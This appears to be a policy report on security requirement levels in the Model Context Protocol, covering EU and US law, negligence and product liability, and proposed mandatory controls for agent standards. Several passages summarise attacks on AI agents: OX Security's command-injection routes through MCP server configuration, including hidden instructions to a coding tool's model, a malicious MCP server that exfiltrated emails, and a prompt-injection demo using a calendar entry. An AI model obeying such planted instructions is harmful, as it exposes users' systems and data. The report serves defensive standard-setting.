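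The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. According to the Linux Foundation's *The CRA Readiness Reality*, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 2026, and full compliance is due in December 2027. About four in ten of the survey respondents who had heard of the act didn't know whether it applied to their organisation.

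From December 2027, products will have to come with secure default settings and protect against unauthorised access where the maker's risk assessment shows a need. This could affect agent software more than any keyword change in MCP. A company that sells an MCP server for customer records would find it hard to justify shipping the server open to all callers. The Commission has requested general standards under the act and others for particular product types, such as browsers, password managers and routers, but none specifically for agent protocols.

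In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In October, Bucknall and colleagues cited its concept paper on how agents prove their identity and receive permissions, and its request for comments on agent security. Comments were due by 2 April on the concept paper and by 9 March on agent security, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Of the three efforts, NIST's is closest to the subject of MCP's authorization page. But its guidance is voluntary, and would become a duty only if a law, a regulator or a customer required it. Bucknall and colleagues also mention work on agent standards at the ITU and at a Chinese government research academy.

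### Whether MCP could give a presumption of conformity

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish formal standards organisations, such as ISO and the ITU, from industry consortia without government recognition, such as the IETF and the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP. For a standard to give a presumption of conformity under EU law, it must be a harmonised standard, which has to come from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI at the Commission's request. MCP therefore can't give the presumption by itself, however many companies use it, and neither can an RFC or even an ISO standard.

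MCP's text could become a harmonised standard indirectly. ISO and IEC have a procedure for adopting specifications written elsewhere, which the Linux Foundation has used for SPDX, a format for listing software components. A European body would then have to adopt the text as a European standard in response to a Commission request, and the Commission would have to cite it. This would take years, and MCP has had five revisions in less than two years. Under both acts, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if suitable harmonised standards are missing. These give the same presumption of conformity, and the Commission could base them on an outside protocol.

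The UK's approach is more flexible. Its regulations already accept labels from Japan and Singapore, so ministers could in principle, with Parliament's approval, also accept conformance to an agent protocol for products the regime covers.

But recognizing the whole of the present MCP text would achieve little, because the presumption would then extend to servers that check nobody's identity. The Commission refused the presumption for devices without passwords and would presumably refuse it for servers without authorization. It would be simpler for the standards body to write and submit a profile of MCP that requires authorization for remote servers with sensitive data.

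### An insurer with an open MCP server

Suppose a health insurer in the EU runs a remote MCP server that its employees' agents use to look up customers' claims. The server passes every official test but does not implement authorization, so anyone who can reach it over the network can read the claims.

A tester would probably find that the server conforms to MCP, despite the vague requirement for "proper access controls", but the insurer's legal position is much worse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, and medical claims are highly sensitive. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, also requires the insurer to limit access to what people need for approved tasks and to use strong authentication. Neither law exempts software that follows its specification, and conformance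 to MCP creates no presumption of compliance with either.

The insurer breaks the law by leaving the risk uncontrolled, but it doesn't have to switch on MCP's authorization to control that risk. It could instead put the server behind a gateway that checks each employee's identity and passes on only requests for claims that the employee handles. The insurer could then meet its duties, even though the server itself would still have no authorization and a test of the server alone would give the same result as before. A private network without such a gateway would probably not be enough, since every employee could still read every claim.

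The duty also depends on what data the server offers. If it offered only clinic addresses, which are already on the insurer's website, letting anyone read them might be lawful. The insurer would still have to prevent strangers from changing the addresses or using the server to reach other systems.

The Cyber Resilience Act adds a duty for outside suppliers. If the insurer buys the server as a software product after December 2027, the vendor will have to ship it with secure default settings. The act doesn't apply if the insurer's own developers wrote the server for internal use, because nobody has put a product on the market. The insurer's duties to protect the claims are the same in both cases.

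A supervisor inspecting the insurer would want to know who decided to leave out authorization and what they used instead. MCP doesn't require anyone to record this. EN 303 645 would have required a written justification if authorization had been one of its recommendations, and the insurer would be wise to keep one anyway.

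## Liability when an optional control was left out

A supervisor can inspect a company before anyone is hurt, but a court usually hears about a missing control only after the damage is done, when it has to decide who pays.

Suppose a heating company runs a remote MCP server that lets its customers adjust their boilers through AI agents. The server doesn't check who is calling. Someone tells an agent to practise on public MCP servers, and the agent switches off the heating in a stranger's rented house during a hard frost. The pipes burst and ruin $30,000 worth of the tenant's belongings. An access check would have refused the agent's request. The tenant sues the heating company, which has to explain why it left the check out. How convincing its explanation sounds will depend on whether the protocol marked the check MUST, SHOULD or MAY. The real MCP specification makes the check optional, so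 the MAY version of the case is the realistic one.

### What counts as reasonable care

Under US negligence law, which varies by state, the tenant has to prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an actual loss. The duty is usually to take reasonable care under the circumstances. The *standard of care* is what reasonable care requires in a particular case, such as which precautions a reasonable heating company would have taken with this server.

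Learned Hand, a US federal judge, expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the access check costs $5,000 a year, and an open server carries a 5% chance each year of a $200,000 loss among the company's customers. P × L is then $10,000, so the company should have paid for the check. If the server could only report temperatures, L might be close to zero.

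The keyword can affect what the company should have known, even though it isn't a term in the Hand formula. A MUST or a SHOULD is a warning that the probability of harm (P) or the size of the loss (L) may be higher than the company assumed. A ready-made check in the SDK also lowers the burden of taking the precaution (B). Courts rarely have exact figures for these terms, and juries usually just decide whether the defendant took reasonable care.

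If the agent had turned the heating up and cost the tenant only a large gas bill, many US courts would reject the negligence claim, because they generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. This matters for agents that pay invoices or place orders, whose mistakes may cause only financial losses.

### Why common practice is not a defence

The heating company might point out that about four in ten of the live MCP servers surveyed by Zhou and colleagues had no access check. US courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it as sufficient.

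The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening weather, and four other tows took shelter in time, partly because of the forecasts. The two tugs missed them because the only radios on board belonged to the masters and didn't work. Most tug owners didn't supply radios then, and only one company did so as a rule.

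Hand, who also wrote this opinion, accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. But a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it could warn a tug's crew of dangers they had no other way to learn about. The court technically found the tugs unseaworthy, but judges have cited the opinion in negligence cases ever since, including in a federal court in Wisconsin in 2023.

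The heating company is in a similar position to the tugs' owner. Most servers in the survey had some kind of check, so the company can't easily argue that one was impractical. Many of the open servers were only demonstrations, so a fairer comparison is with companies whose servers control equipment in people's homes.

### Breaking a law and breaking a standard

If a state law required access checks on remote heating controls, the tenant might be able to argue *negligence per se*, meaning that breaking the law was itself negligent. The tenant then wouldn't have to prove what a reasonable company would have done, but the law must be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the tugs' case, a statute on ships' radios didn't help either side because it required transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for forecasts.

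A MUST in MCP is not a law, so breaking it is only evidence of negligence, though possibly strong evidence. This changes if lawmakers adopt the text. *Effect of MUTCD on Tort Liability of Government Transportation Agencies* (National Academies, 2014) reports that US courts have often had to interpret the national manual on road signs and signals, which has three levels much like MUST, SHOULD and MAY. In states that have adopted the manual by statute, such as Idaho, an injured person can argue that violating it is negligence per se. If that argument fails, an ordinary negligence claim can still go ahead, as happened in a suit against Fremont County that the report describes.

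Courts also consider whether a requirement is conditional. In *State Dept. of Highways and Public Transp. v. King*, a Texas case, the manual's "shall" applied only "when an installation is made", and engineers could decide whether to install the sign. The court held that the provision was not mandatory in the legal sense. MCP's token rules similarly apply only if a company adopts authorization, which is optional. If the heating company never adopted it, the tenant can hardly claim the company broke those rules.

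### How courts have read "should"

In the early 1970s OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, copied many provisions from voluntary standards into its rules and tried to enforce the recommendations along with the requirements. Employers objected, and most appeals courts that heard such cases agreed with them. OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) recounts that one court held that a "should" provision was only advice because the committee that wrote the standard had agreed to it only as a recommendation. Another court struck down a guardrail rule in which OSHA had changed "should" to "shall", because the procedure OSHA had used allowed it to adopt standards only word for word.

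US employers must protect workers from "recognized hazards", so OSHA then used the recommendations as proof that a hazard was recognized. The commission that reviews OSHA's penalties rejected this argument whenever the rules still contained a recommendation on the same hazard. In 1984 OSHA revoked 153 provisions, partly so that it could penalise employers for the more serious hazards. It kept 41 others, mostly because employers relied on them for guidance. The steelworkers' union had argued that employers at least learn from recommendations that a serious hazard exists.

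The union's point helps the tenant because, if the access check was a SHOULD, the heating company had been told about the danger, even if it was free to ignore the advice. The OSHA disputes were about government penalties, and a court hearing a compensation claim can give a recommendation more weight.

How much leaving out an optional control counts toward liability depends on the court. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (Sykes, 2013), a student sued her college after two men sexually assaulted her in her dormitory room. Her expert relied on guidelines from an association of campus security professionals, which recommended alarms for propped-open doors. The trial judge excluded this evidence because the guidelines were only aspirational. The federal appeals court ruled that an expert could use them to help show what a careful college would do, although they did not set the standard of care on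 their own, and even a formal industry standard would not have settled the matter. The college could still argue to a jury that the guidelines were too general or out of date.

Courts in Washington, D.C., have been stricter. Sykes quotes a 2006 ruling there that "aspirational practices do not establish the standard of care". According to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Retail Guidelines Don't Establish Standard of Care, Court Rules* (2007), a mother whose son was murdered at a subway station lost her case because her expert could not cite a national standard that required better lighting. The tenant would therefore want an expert who explains why the check was necessary and cites the SHOULD only as support.

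Some rulings on "should" are less relevant than they look. *Ford v. New Hampshire Department of Transportation* (Conboy, 2012) concerned a crash at a junction where an ice storm had knocked out the traffic lights. The road manual recommended that agencies plan for such failures. The court held that "should" left the decision to the agency's judgement, and the claim failed. But the agency had legal immunity for discretionary decisions, which a heating company doesn't have. A case database that carries the New Hampshire Supreme Court's opinion also flags it as overruled.

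For the heating company, the main arguments would be as follows.

| The access check was | The tenant's argument | The company's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | The protocol's authors thought the check essential, and the company ignored them | It had another protection that was just as good |
| SHOULD | The company had been warned and had no good reason to leave the check out | It weighed the risk, and the advice didn't suit its product |
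| MAY | The danger was obvious, whatever the protocol allowed | The authors left the choice open, and many other servers have no check |

On these facts the tenant has a good case in all three rows. The server could switch off strangers' heating in winter, and the company had no other protection. The keyword would matter more if the danger were harder to foresee.

### The EU's new product liability rules

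Suppose the house is in Ireland and the company puts the boiler on the market in 2027. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The tenant would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Software counts as a product (Article 4). The directive also covers a digital service that a product needs to work as intended, and gives the example of a service that controls a smart fridge's temperature.

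EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so the tenant has to rely on the Irish legislation. In a country that misses the deadline, courts would have to interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as its wording allows. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under it.

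Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use, its connections to other products and the relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A court could also consider what MCP recommends, but people are entitled to expect that strangers can't switch off their heating, even if the protocol makes the check optional.

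Article 10 normally leaves the burden of proof with the injured person. But courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law meant to protect against the risk of the damage that person suffered. Breaking a MUST in MCP doesn't trigger this presumption. Breaking the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment might not either, because they concern networks, personal data and fraud, and the tenant's loss came from burst pipes. For products sold from December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to prevent unauthorised access would be a better basis for the presumption.

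A manufacturer can escape liability on several grounds listed in Article 11, but they offer the heating company little help.

| Defence | Would it work here? |
|---|---|
| The defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market | No, the check was missing from the start |
| The defect results from compliance with legal requirements | No, MCP isn't law, and it allows the check |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time | No, access checks are decades old |
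| For a component maker, the defect comes from the design of the whole product | Not for the heating company, but possibly for a supplier |

Conformance to a harmonised standard isn't on the list of defences, even though it creates a presumption of conformity. Under Article 13, the manufacturer also can't reduce its liability because a third party, such as the person who sent the agent, contributed to the damage.

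Only individuals can claim under the directive. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A business whose agent pays a fraudulent invoice would therefore have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law.

### Whether SHOULD creates a duty to record reasons

RFC 2119 expects anyone who departs from a SHOULD to have weighed the implications first. Suppose the access check was a SHOULD, and the heating company has no record of why it left the check out. The tenant's lawyer might argue that the company had to keep one, because a duty to weigh the implications means little if nobody can tell whether it was met. By the time of the trial, the engineers may have left, and those who remain have a strong incentive to remember a careful discussion. Writing down the reasons at the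 time would have taken little effort.

Some engineers already work under such a rule. A Washington State regulation, *Definitions of headings, words, and phrases used in this manual*, lets a road authority depart even from a mandatory provision when local conditions make compliance impossible or impractical, as long as it "fully documents the engineering reasons".

The company could reply that standards bodies ask for records when they want them, as ETSI did in its standard for household devices. According to the National Academies, the 2009 road manual required documentation for an engineering study but not for engineering judgement. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US highway agency's current manual, requires authorities that experiment with new signs to report on them twice a year. RFC 2119 has no similar requirement, and a private document can't create a legal duty on its own.

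A duty to keep records might also have bad effects. If a memo shows that the company knew about the danger and left out the control to save $5,000, a US jury might award punitive damages on top of compensation. Companies might respond by writing bland memos or by not looking into the danger at all.

The company has the better legal argument. Negligence depends on whether it was reasonable to leave out the check. If a careful company would also have left it out, the lack of a memo doesn't make the company negligent. Even an excellent memo can't justify an unreasonable decision. A memo is still valuable as evidence, especially in a close case, where a note about an alternative protection could persuade a jury that the company took the risk seriously.

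The EU directive gives companies mixed incentives about keeping records. Under Article 9, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the tenant has shown that the claim is plausible, and if the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The company can't be ordered to disclose memos it never wrote, but without records it will find it harder to contradict the tenant's expert.

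### False claims of conformance

The heating company might have advertised that its server "conforms to MCP". If the access check was a MUST, the claim was false, and customers who relied on it have a separate ground for suing. If the check was a SHOULD or a MAY, the claim could be true. A claim that the server "follows all MCP security recommendations" would be false if the check was a SHOULD.

In the US, a specific factual claim about goods can become an *express warranty*, a promise that forms part of the sale. A buyer who sues for breach of warranty doesn't have to prove carelessness and can recover financial losses that negligence law often excludes. The tenant didn't buy the boiler, so the landlord may be the only one who can sue this way. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive advertising, and it judges an ad by its overall impression, so "Conforms to MCP" next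 to a picture of a padlock could be deceptive even if literally true.

Companies that sell to the US government also risk having to pay for false claims about security, even without a breach. In July 2025 the Department of Justice announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had falsely claimed its software met cybersecurity standards, including ISO and NIST standards. The government alleged that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations.

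In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from displaying a quality mark without authorisation or falsely telling consumers that a public or private body has approved a product. A product's presentation also counts under Article 7 of the liability directive, so promoting its security can raise the level of safety people are entitled to expect.

Certifiers can be liable for their own statements. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. The publisher had encouraged people to trust the shoes, though it hadn't made or sold them. A certifier that confirmed an access check without testing it could face a similar claim.

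### Who may have to pay

The tenant's most obvious claim is against the heating company, because it operated the server, knew what the server could do and could have switched on a check. But the tenant could also claim against parties further along the chain.

**The specification's authors** made the check optional. US courts have usually been reluctant to hold standards bodies liable to third parties. One exception is *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), where a patient had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the association because it had not required its members to use an available screening test for donated blood. The association inspected and accredited blood banks, and hospitals and the government relied on its standards. MCP's maintainers have much less control over the products that use their protocol.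 But Bucknall and colleagues conclude that a few people and companies make the decisions about agent protocols, and a claimant might cite this to argue that the authors carry more responsibility. The EU directive probably doesn't cover the authors, since it doesn't treat information as a product.

**The SDK's maintainers** may have supplied code without a check, or with the check switched off. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability, but a disclaimer may not bind a tenant who never accepted the licence. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2). If the heating company builds such software into its product, it is liable for any resulting defect. A business that supplies an SDK commercially could be liable as the maker of a defective component.

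**The deployer**, here the landlord, chose the boiler and had it installed. Landlords can't be expected to inspect a server's code, but the tenant would have a reasonable claim against the landlord if the installation guide included an instruction to switch on the access check and the landlord didn't follow it. The person who sent the agent to practise on other people's servers may be liable too.

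Several parties can be liable for the same loss. In the tug case, the court held both the tug owner and the barge owner liable to the owners of the coal. The barge owner was liable because the barges leaked and their pumps failed.

### OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about who must secure the way AI applications launch local MCP servers. The command that starts such a server comes from the application's configuration, and the SDKs pass it on without checking it, so an outsider who can change the configuration can run commands on the computer running the application.

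OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes four ways to do this, including through web forms open to strangers and hidden instructions to the AI model in a coding tool. OX ran commands on six live platforms, and nine of 11 MCP server directories accepted its malicious test entry. It estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

OX wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs to launch only approved commands. According to OX, Anthropic declined and left it to developers to clean up untrusted input. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic's reply that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, likewise assigned responsibility to application developers. The makers of FastMCP, another toolkit, cited the MCP specification, under which the SDK is supposed to launch a program. Each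 company could therefore tell someone whose computer was taken over that another party was responsible.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because a function for launching programs has to launch programs, and only an application's developer knows whether strangers can edit its configuration. Developers can also fix the problem themselves, and three of the ten products in OX's vulnerability list had been patched. One proposed fix would also have broken the way existing local servers start.

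But the SDKs' maintainers could have protected thousands of products with one change, and Anthropic had known about the problem since January. OX sells tools that detect the problem, so it gains from the publicity, but its successful attacks are hard to dismiss. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub's own installation resisted the attacks, which shows that protection was feasible. But it takes the many installations that failed as evidence that developers are not installing servers safely.

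If a stranger used a public web form to take over a customer's computer, the developer who connected the form to the launch command would probably be easier to sue than the SDK's maintainers. The case against the maintainers gets stronger as evidence builds up that developers keep making the same mistake. US law often requires a manufacturer to warn of dangers that it knows about and its customers may not, even if it doesn't have to redesign the product. A claimant would also have to work out whom to name. The design dates from when Anthropic ran MCP alone, but Anthropic had already given the project to the Agentic AI Foundation when OX reported the problem.

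## Which controls agent standards should make mandatory

A clear requirement could have prevented much of the argument between OX Security and Anthropic, because it would have named the party that has to check the launch command. The general case for more mandatory controls runs like this:

1. People often leave optional security controls unused.
2. Certifiers and regulators act mainly on requirements, so a recommended control gets less of their attention.
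3. A failing agent can harm people who had no say in its settings.
4. If a specification required a control, more products would have it in working order, at a cost worth paying.

Agent standards should therefore use MUST for their most important controls. Each step in the argument is open to objections, and answering them leaves fewer controls that qualify for MUST.

### Optional controls that spread anyway

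Optional controls can come into wide use. HTTPS and SSH both did, and most of the live MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed had an access check. But by the later stages of HTTPS's spread, website operators who wanted to avoid Chrome's warnings had little choice but to use it, even though the IETF's text left it optional.

Tool annotations, the labels that describe what an MCP tool does, are a useful comparison because they take so little work to add. A server's author can mark a tool as read-only in one line of code, yet the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations reports that many servers ship without them. This is probably because the author does the work while the client's user gets the benefit of better-aimed confirmation prompts. The claim that optional controls go unused holds best for controls like these, which mainly help someone other than the person who adds them.

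### What certifiers and regulators need

Regulators can often act without a MUST in the standard. The health insurer with an open server, for example, breaks EU law regardless of MCP's recommendations. Testers and product certifiers depend more on the keywords, because an SDK can probably ignore every recommendation in MCP's official test suite and still get a perfect score.

A MUST is of little use if nobody can test it, as with MCP's vague rule on "proper access controls". Standards writers can often fix such a rule by requiring a specific result.

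Some untestable MUSTs are still worth keeping. The rule on keeping refresh tokens confidential guides developers, a certifier can inspect how the tokens are stored, and a court can consider the rule after a theft.

### Harm to others and the limit in RFC 2119

Agents can harm people who never chose their settings, such as customers whose records sit on an open server, but not every control protects such people in every setting. A developer who lets a coding agent delete files on a test machine without asking mainly risks their own work. A MUST that required the agent to ask first would take away the developer's choice without protecting anyone else.

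RFC 2119 restricts MUST to sparing use, where it is needed for interoperation or to limit harm. A server without access checks works with every client, so a standard that makes those checks mandatory has to justify them as limiting harm. It is easier to justify "refuse unknown callers" on that ground than "use OAuth".

Using MUST sparingly also helps developers see which rules protect people. MCP's page on tools uses MUST both for the characters allowed in a header name and for the validation of tool inputs.

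### Would a MUST work?

Yang and colleagues report that the official MCP SDKs omitted unconditional MUSTs about as often as other clauses. According to WorkOS (2026), developers still widely omit two token requirements. Since June 2025, a client MUST name the server for which it wants a token, and the server MUST check that the token was meant for it. If the server skips this check, someone who obtains a token for one server may be able to use it on another. WorkOS sells login software, so it has an interest in the subject, but Yang and colleagues also found that developers omit mandatory requirements.

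A MUST gives other people something to enforce. A tester can fail a product that violates it, a directory can reject the product, and a buyer can complain that the claim of conformance was false. If nobody does any of this, the stronger keyword may achieve very little. Standards writers should therefore ask who will turn away products that violate a MUST before they write it.

Small developers would also have to do much of the work. Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 open servers, and most of those they examined were tests or demonstrations. If adding a login took three working days, a MUST for every server would take these developers nearly 10,000 days, largely to protect data that isn't sensitive. Standards should exempt such servers, and the SDKs should include a ready-made check. Anthropic similarly advises developers to use full OAuth for sensitive data, but suggests no login, with an overall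 limit on requests, for public data with a low risk of abuse.

A standard also risks requiring the wrong technique, which may then be slow to remove. MCP still includes Dynamic Client Registration, even though it was never a MUST. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, the maintainers' new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

This is a good argument against requiring new techniques, but not against requiring old ones. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes to MCP authorization introduce no fundamentally new concepts, and that OAuth deployments have dealt with the same concerns for years.

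### Five criteria

The objections suggest five things to ask about a control:

- Does its absence harm people who didn't choose the settings?
- Can someone other than the developer observe whether it works?
- What does it cost, especially for small developers and harmless uses?
- Does it help the first people who adopt it, or only once others have it too?
- Is the technique mature enough that the standard won't have to replace it soon?

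A general standard should make a security control a MUST only if leaving it out could harm others. If the control would burden harmless uses, the MUST should be conditional. If the control depends on others adopting it, the standard should announce a date when the MUST takes effect. If no reliable technique exists, the standard should use SHOULD and state the reason, because nobody could meet a MUST.

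Below are the answers for six controls. An asterisk marks a judgement that a well-informed reader could easily dispute.

| Control | Harm to others without it | Observable from outside | Cost | Useful before others adopt it | Mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication of callers by remote servers | Often | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Signed agent identity | Sometimes | Yes | Moderate | Barely | Signatures yes, trust between strangers no* |
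| Notice of changed tools | Sometimes* | Mostly | Low | Yes, if clients compare versions themselves | Yes |
| Audit records | Indirectly* | No | Low to moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval of consequential actions | Often | Partly | High for unattended agents | Yes | Partly* |
| Treatment of untrusted tool output | Often | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No |

These answers lead to the following recommendations.

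| Control | Level | Default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication of callers by remote servers | MUST, except for servers that only let people read public data* | Refuse unknown callers | Tests with no token, an expired token and another server's token |
| Signed agent identity | Clients MUST be able to verify signatures; publishers SHOULD sign, with a date for a MUST* | Reject a card whose signature is invalid, or missing where the client expects one | Tests with altered cards and removed signatures |
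| Notice of changed tools | Clients MUST compare tools with the versions the user approved*; servers SHOULD send notice | Pause a changed tool until someone approves it | A test that changes a description between two calls |
| Audit records | MUST for actions that change something, SHOULD for the rest* | On, with a fixed retention period | Inspection that matches a sample of actions with the records |
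| Human approval of consequential actions | Clients MUST implement it; profiles and laws decide who has to use it* | Ask, unless a trusted source marks the tool as safe | A test with an unlabelled tool, and inspection of the service that carries out the action |
| Treatment of untrusted tool output | SHOULD, until a reliable technique exists* | Block outgoing data once an agent has read both private data and untrusted content | Repeated attacks, with published success rates |

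### The disputable judgements

**Authentication.** The exemption for public data depends on the operator's honesty and competence. The company that exposed its customer records by mistake might also have wrongly declared them public on a form. Requiring operators to switch authentication off deliberately would catch some of these errors. An operator could also require a login for public data, to limit how often each caller uses the server.

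**Signed identity.** A signature is useful only if the client knows whose signatures to trust. The vendor post *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists what else an operator must decide, including how to obtain the keys and what to do when someone revokes one. In the software kit described in AG2's *Card Signing*, signing and verifying are separate features, and a developer has to switch on each one.

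Certificate verification may be an easier requirement to start with. A 2025 version of A2A required HTTPS in production but only recommended that clients verify the server's certificate. A client that skips this step has an encrypted connection, but possibly to an impostor. Verification is mature and already built into most software, so making it a MUST should have taken priority over requiring signed cards.

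Comparing a tool's description with its earlier version catches a server that adds malicious instructions to the description, but not one that changes only what the tool does. Bucknall and colleagues mention an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over 15 versions and then secretly copied emails to an outside server. Standards should still require the comparison because it takes little effort, but users shouldn't treat it as a guarantee that a tool is safe.

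**Audit records.** Zheng and Zhang found that none of the four protocols they compared requires comprehensive audit trails. Their own principle requires at least as many audit records as messages at all times. An agent could meet this requirement with empty records, and full records of every message would create a new store of private data that someone could steal.

Anthropic's directory policy already prohibits servers from collecting unnecessary conversation data, "even for logging purposes". A record of who did what, when and with whose permission would be enough for most investigations. The table therefore requires records only for actions that change something, although a hospital would also want to know who read a patient's file.

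MCP's users disagree about human approval. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which confines an agent to an environment where it can do little damage. Businesses want more labels than MCP has. Both can be right about their own products, so the table requires clients to include approval but not to use it every time.

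For tool labels, the default matters more than whether the standard says MUST or SHOULD. The default in MCP is to assume that a tool without labels may destroy data, but clients differ in how strictly they apply it. A tester could check a client by offering it an unlabelled tool and seeing whether it runs the tool without asking.

The server can also request confirmation from the user. Supabase, a database company, plans to have its tools do this before running a query that would delete data, according to its head of product in the Model Context Protocol release post. The server has the information needed to determine what the query would do, but a badly built client could still answer the request without showing it to anyone.

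MCP currently requires that servers MUST sanitize tool outputs. This report recommends weakening that rule because no filter reliably separates malicious instructions from legitimate ones, so developers don't know how to comply. A narrower MUST could cover removing hidden characters, which is possible. Critics could fairly reply that lowering a security requirement makes security seem less important, and that some developers will stop trying to sanitize outputs.

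The suggested default relies on what the writer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Researchers demonstrated the danger with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. An attacker needs all three, so software outside the model can prevent the theft by blocking one of them, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Under this default, an agent could no longer read a web page, look up a customer and send an email in one session without help from a person.

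### A profile for those with more to lose

A *profile* makes some of a general specification's options compulsory for one use, so a single requirement level doesn't have to apply to everyone. OAuth is a good example. When the IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012, a malicious phone app could sometimes intercept the code that a login page sent back to the real app and exchange it for access to the user's account.

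PKCE, published in 2015 as an optional extension, prevents a thief from exchanging a stolen authorization code for a token. The app invents a random secret and sends only a hash of it (a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly reverse) with the login request. To exchange the code for a token, the app must then present the secret itself, which a thief who has only the code can't do.

In 2017 the IETF said that phone and desktop apps MUST use PKCE. In January 2025 it extended this requirement to all clients that cannot keep a permanent password secret, but it only recommends PKCE for clients that can.

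Banks adopted stricter rules through FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-value services. FAPI 2.0 requires PKCE for every client and ties each token to the client that requested it, so another client can't use a stolen token. Developers can certify their products by running the Foundation's tests, submitting the results and signing a declaration. Brazil's open finance system requires participating banks to get this certification.

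An MCP profile for servers with sensitive data could work as FAPI does, without adding requirements for servers that only provide weather forecasts. But a profile protects only the services that adopt it. FAPI spread partly because regulators and banking schemes required it, and nobody has that role for agents yet.

### Requirements with a date

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, sets dates on which some new requirements become mandatory. Version 4.0 came out in March 2022 with 64 new requirements, of which 51 were only best practice until 31 March 2025. One of the 51 extended multi-factor login from administrators and remote users to almost everyone with access to the systems that hold card data. Companies had three years to prepare and knew the day assessors would start checking.

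Even so, the council behind the standard adjusted the plan two months before the deadline. It dropped two requirements on payment-page scripts for many small merchants that outsource card handling, provided they confirmed that their sites weren't open to script attacks. A deadline makes a requirement credible, but a standards body may still find out late that the requirement is too burdensome for some of the people it applies to.

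In MCP, authorization servers SHOULD identify themselves in their replies with an issuer parameter. The parameter prevents an attack that is a particular concern for MCP because one client often deals with many servers. It is only a SHOULD because not all servers send the parameter yet, according to Model Context Protocol. This is expected to become a MUST, but no date has been set. In a later version, clients will reject replies without the parameter, according to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate.

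Under the interim rule, an authorization server that sends the identifier MUST also announce this in its published settings. The Model Context Protocol text specifies how clients respond in each case.

| Server announced the identifier | Reply contains it | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the expected one |
| Yes | No | Rejects the reply |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the expected one |
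| No | No | Proceeds |

If a server has announced the identifier, an attacker therefore can't get past the check by removing it from the server's reply. Servers that adopt the feature early are protected at once, and older ones keep working. A2A's signed cards lack such an announcement, so an attacker can simply remove a signature.

Some vendors will need no extra work to meet the later MUST. Duende Software (2026) tells customers that its authorization server already sends the identifier by default. FAPI 2.0 also requires it, so products built for banks should be ready. The maintainers could probably set a date for the MUST now, perhaps with the twelve months' notice they give before removing a feature.

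### Directories that require what the protocol leaves optional

Anthropic and OpenAI run directories where users of their AI products find MCP servers, and both require annotations that MCP makes optional. Anthropic requires a title on every tool and a label on any tool that only reads data or that modifies or deletes it. OpenAI requires three labels on every tool, with a written justification for each, and a current scan of the live server.

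Anthropic and OpenAI enforce these rules by rejecting submissions. Missing annotations were the most common problem in submissions to Anthropic's directory and accounted for 30% of rejections, and the developers had to change their code to be accepted. OpenAI also lists wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a notice that some labels did not match what the tools did. Reviewers evidently check whether labels are accurate as well as present.

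The same developer couldn't tell whether reviewers also wanted a fourth label that OpenAI's documentation calls optional. Private rules can be unclear in this way, and they can differ between directories. They also don't apply to servers that users add by address. And a label is still a statement by the server's author, so a server could pass the review and change its behaviour later.

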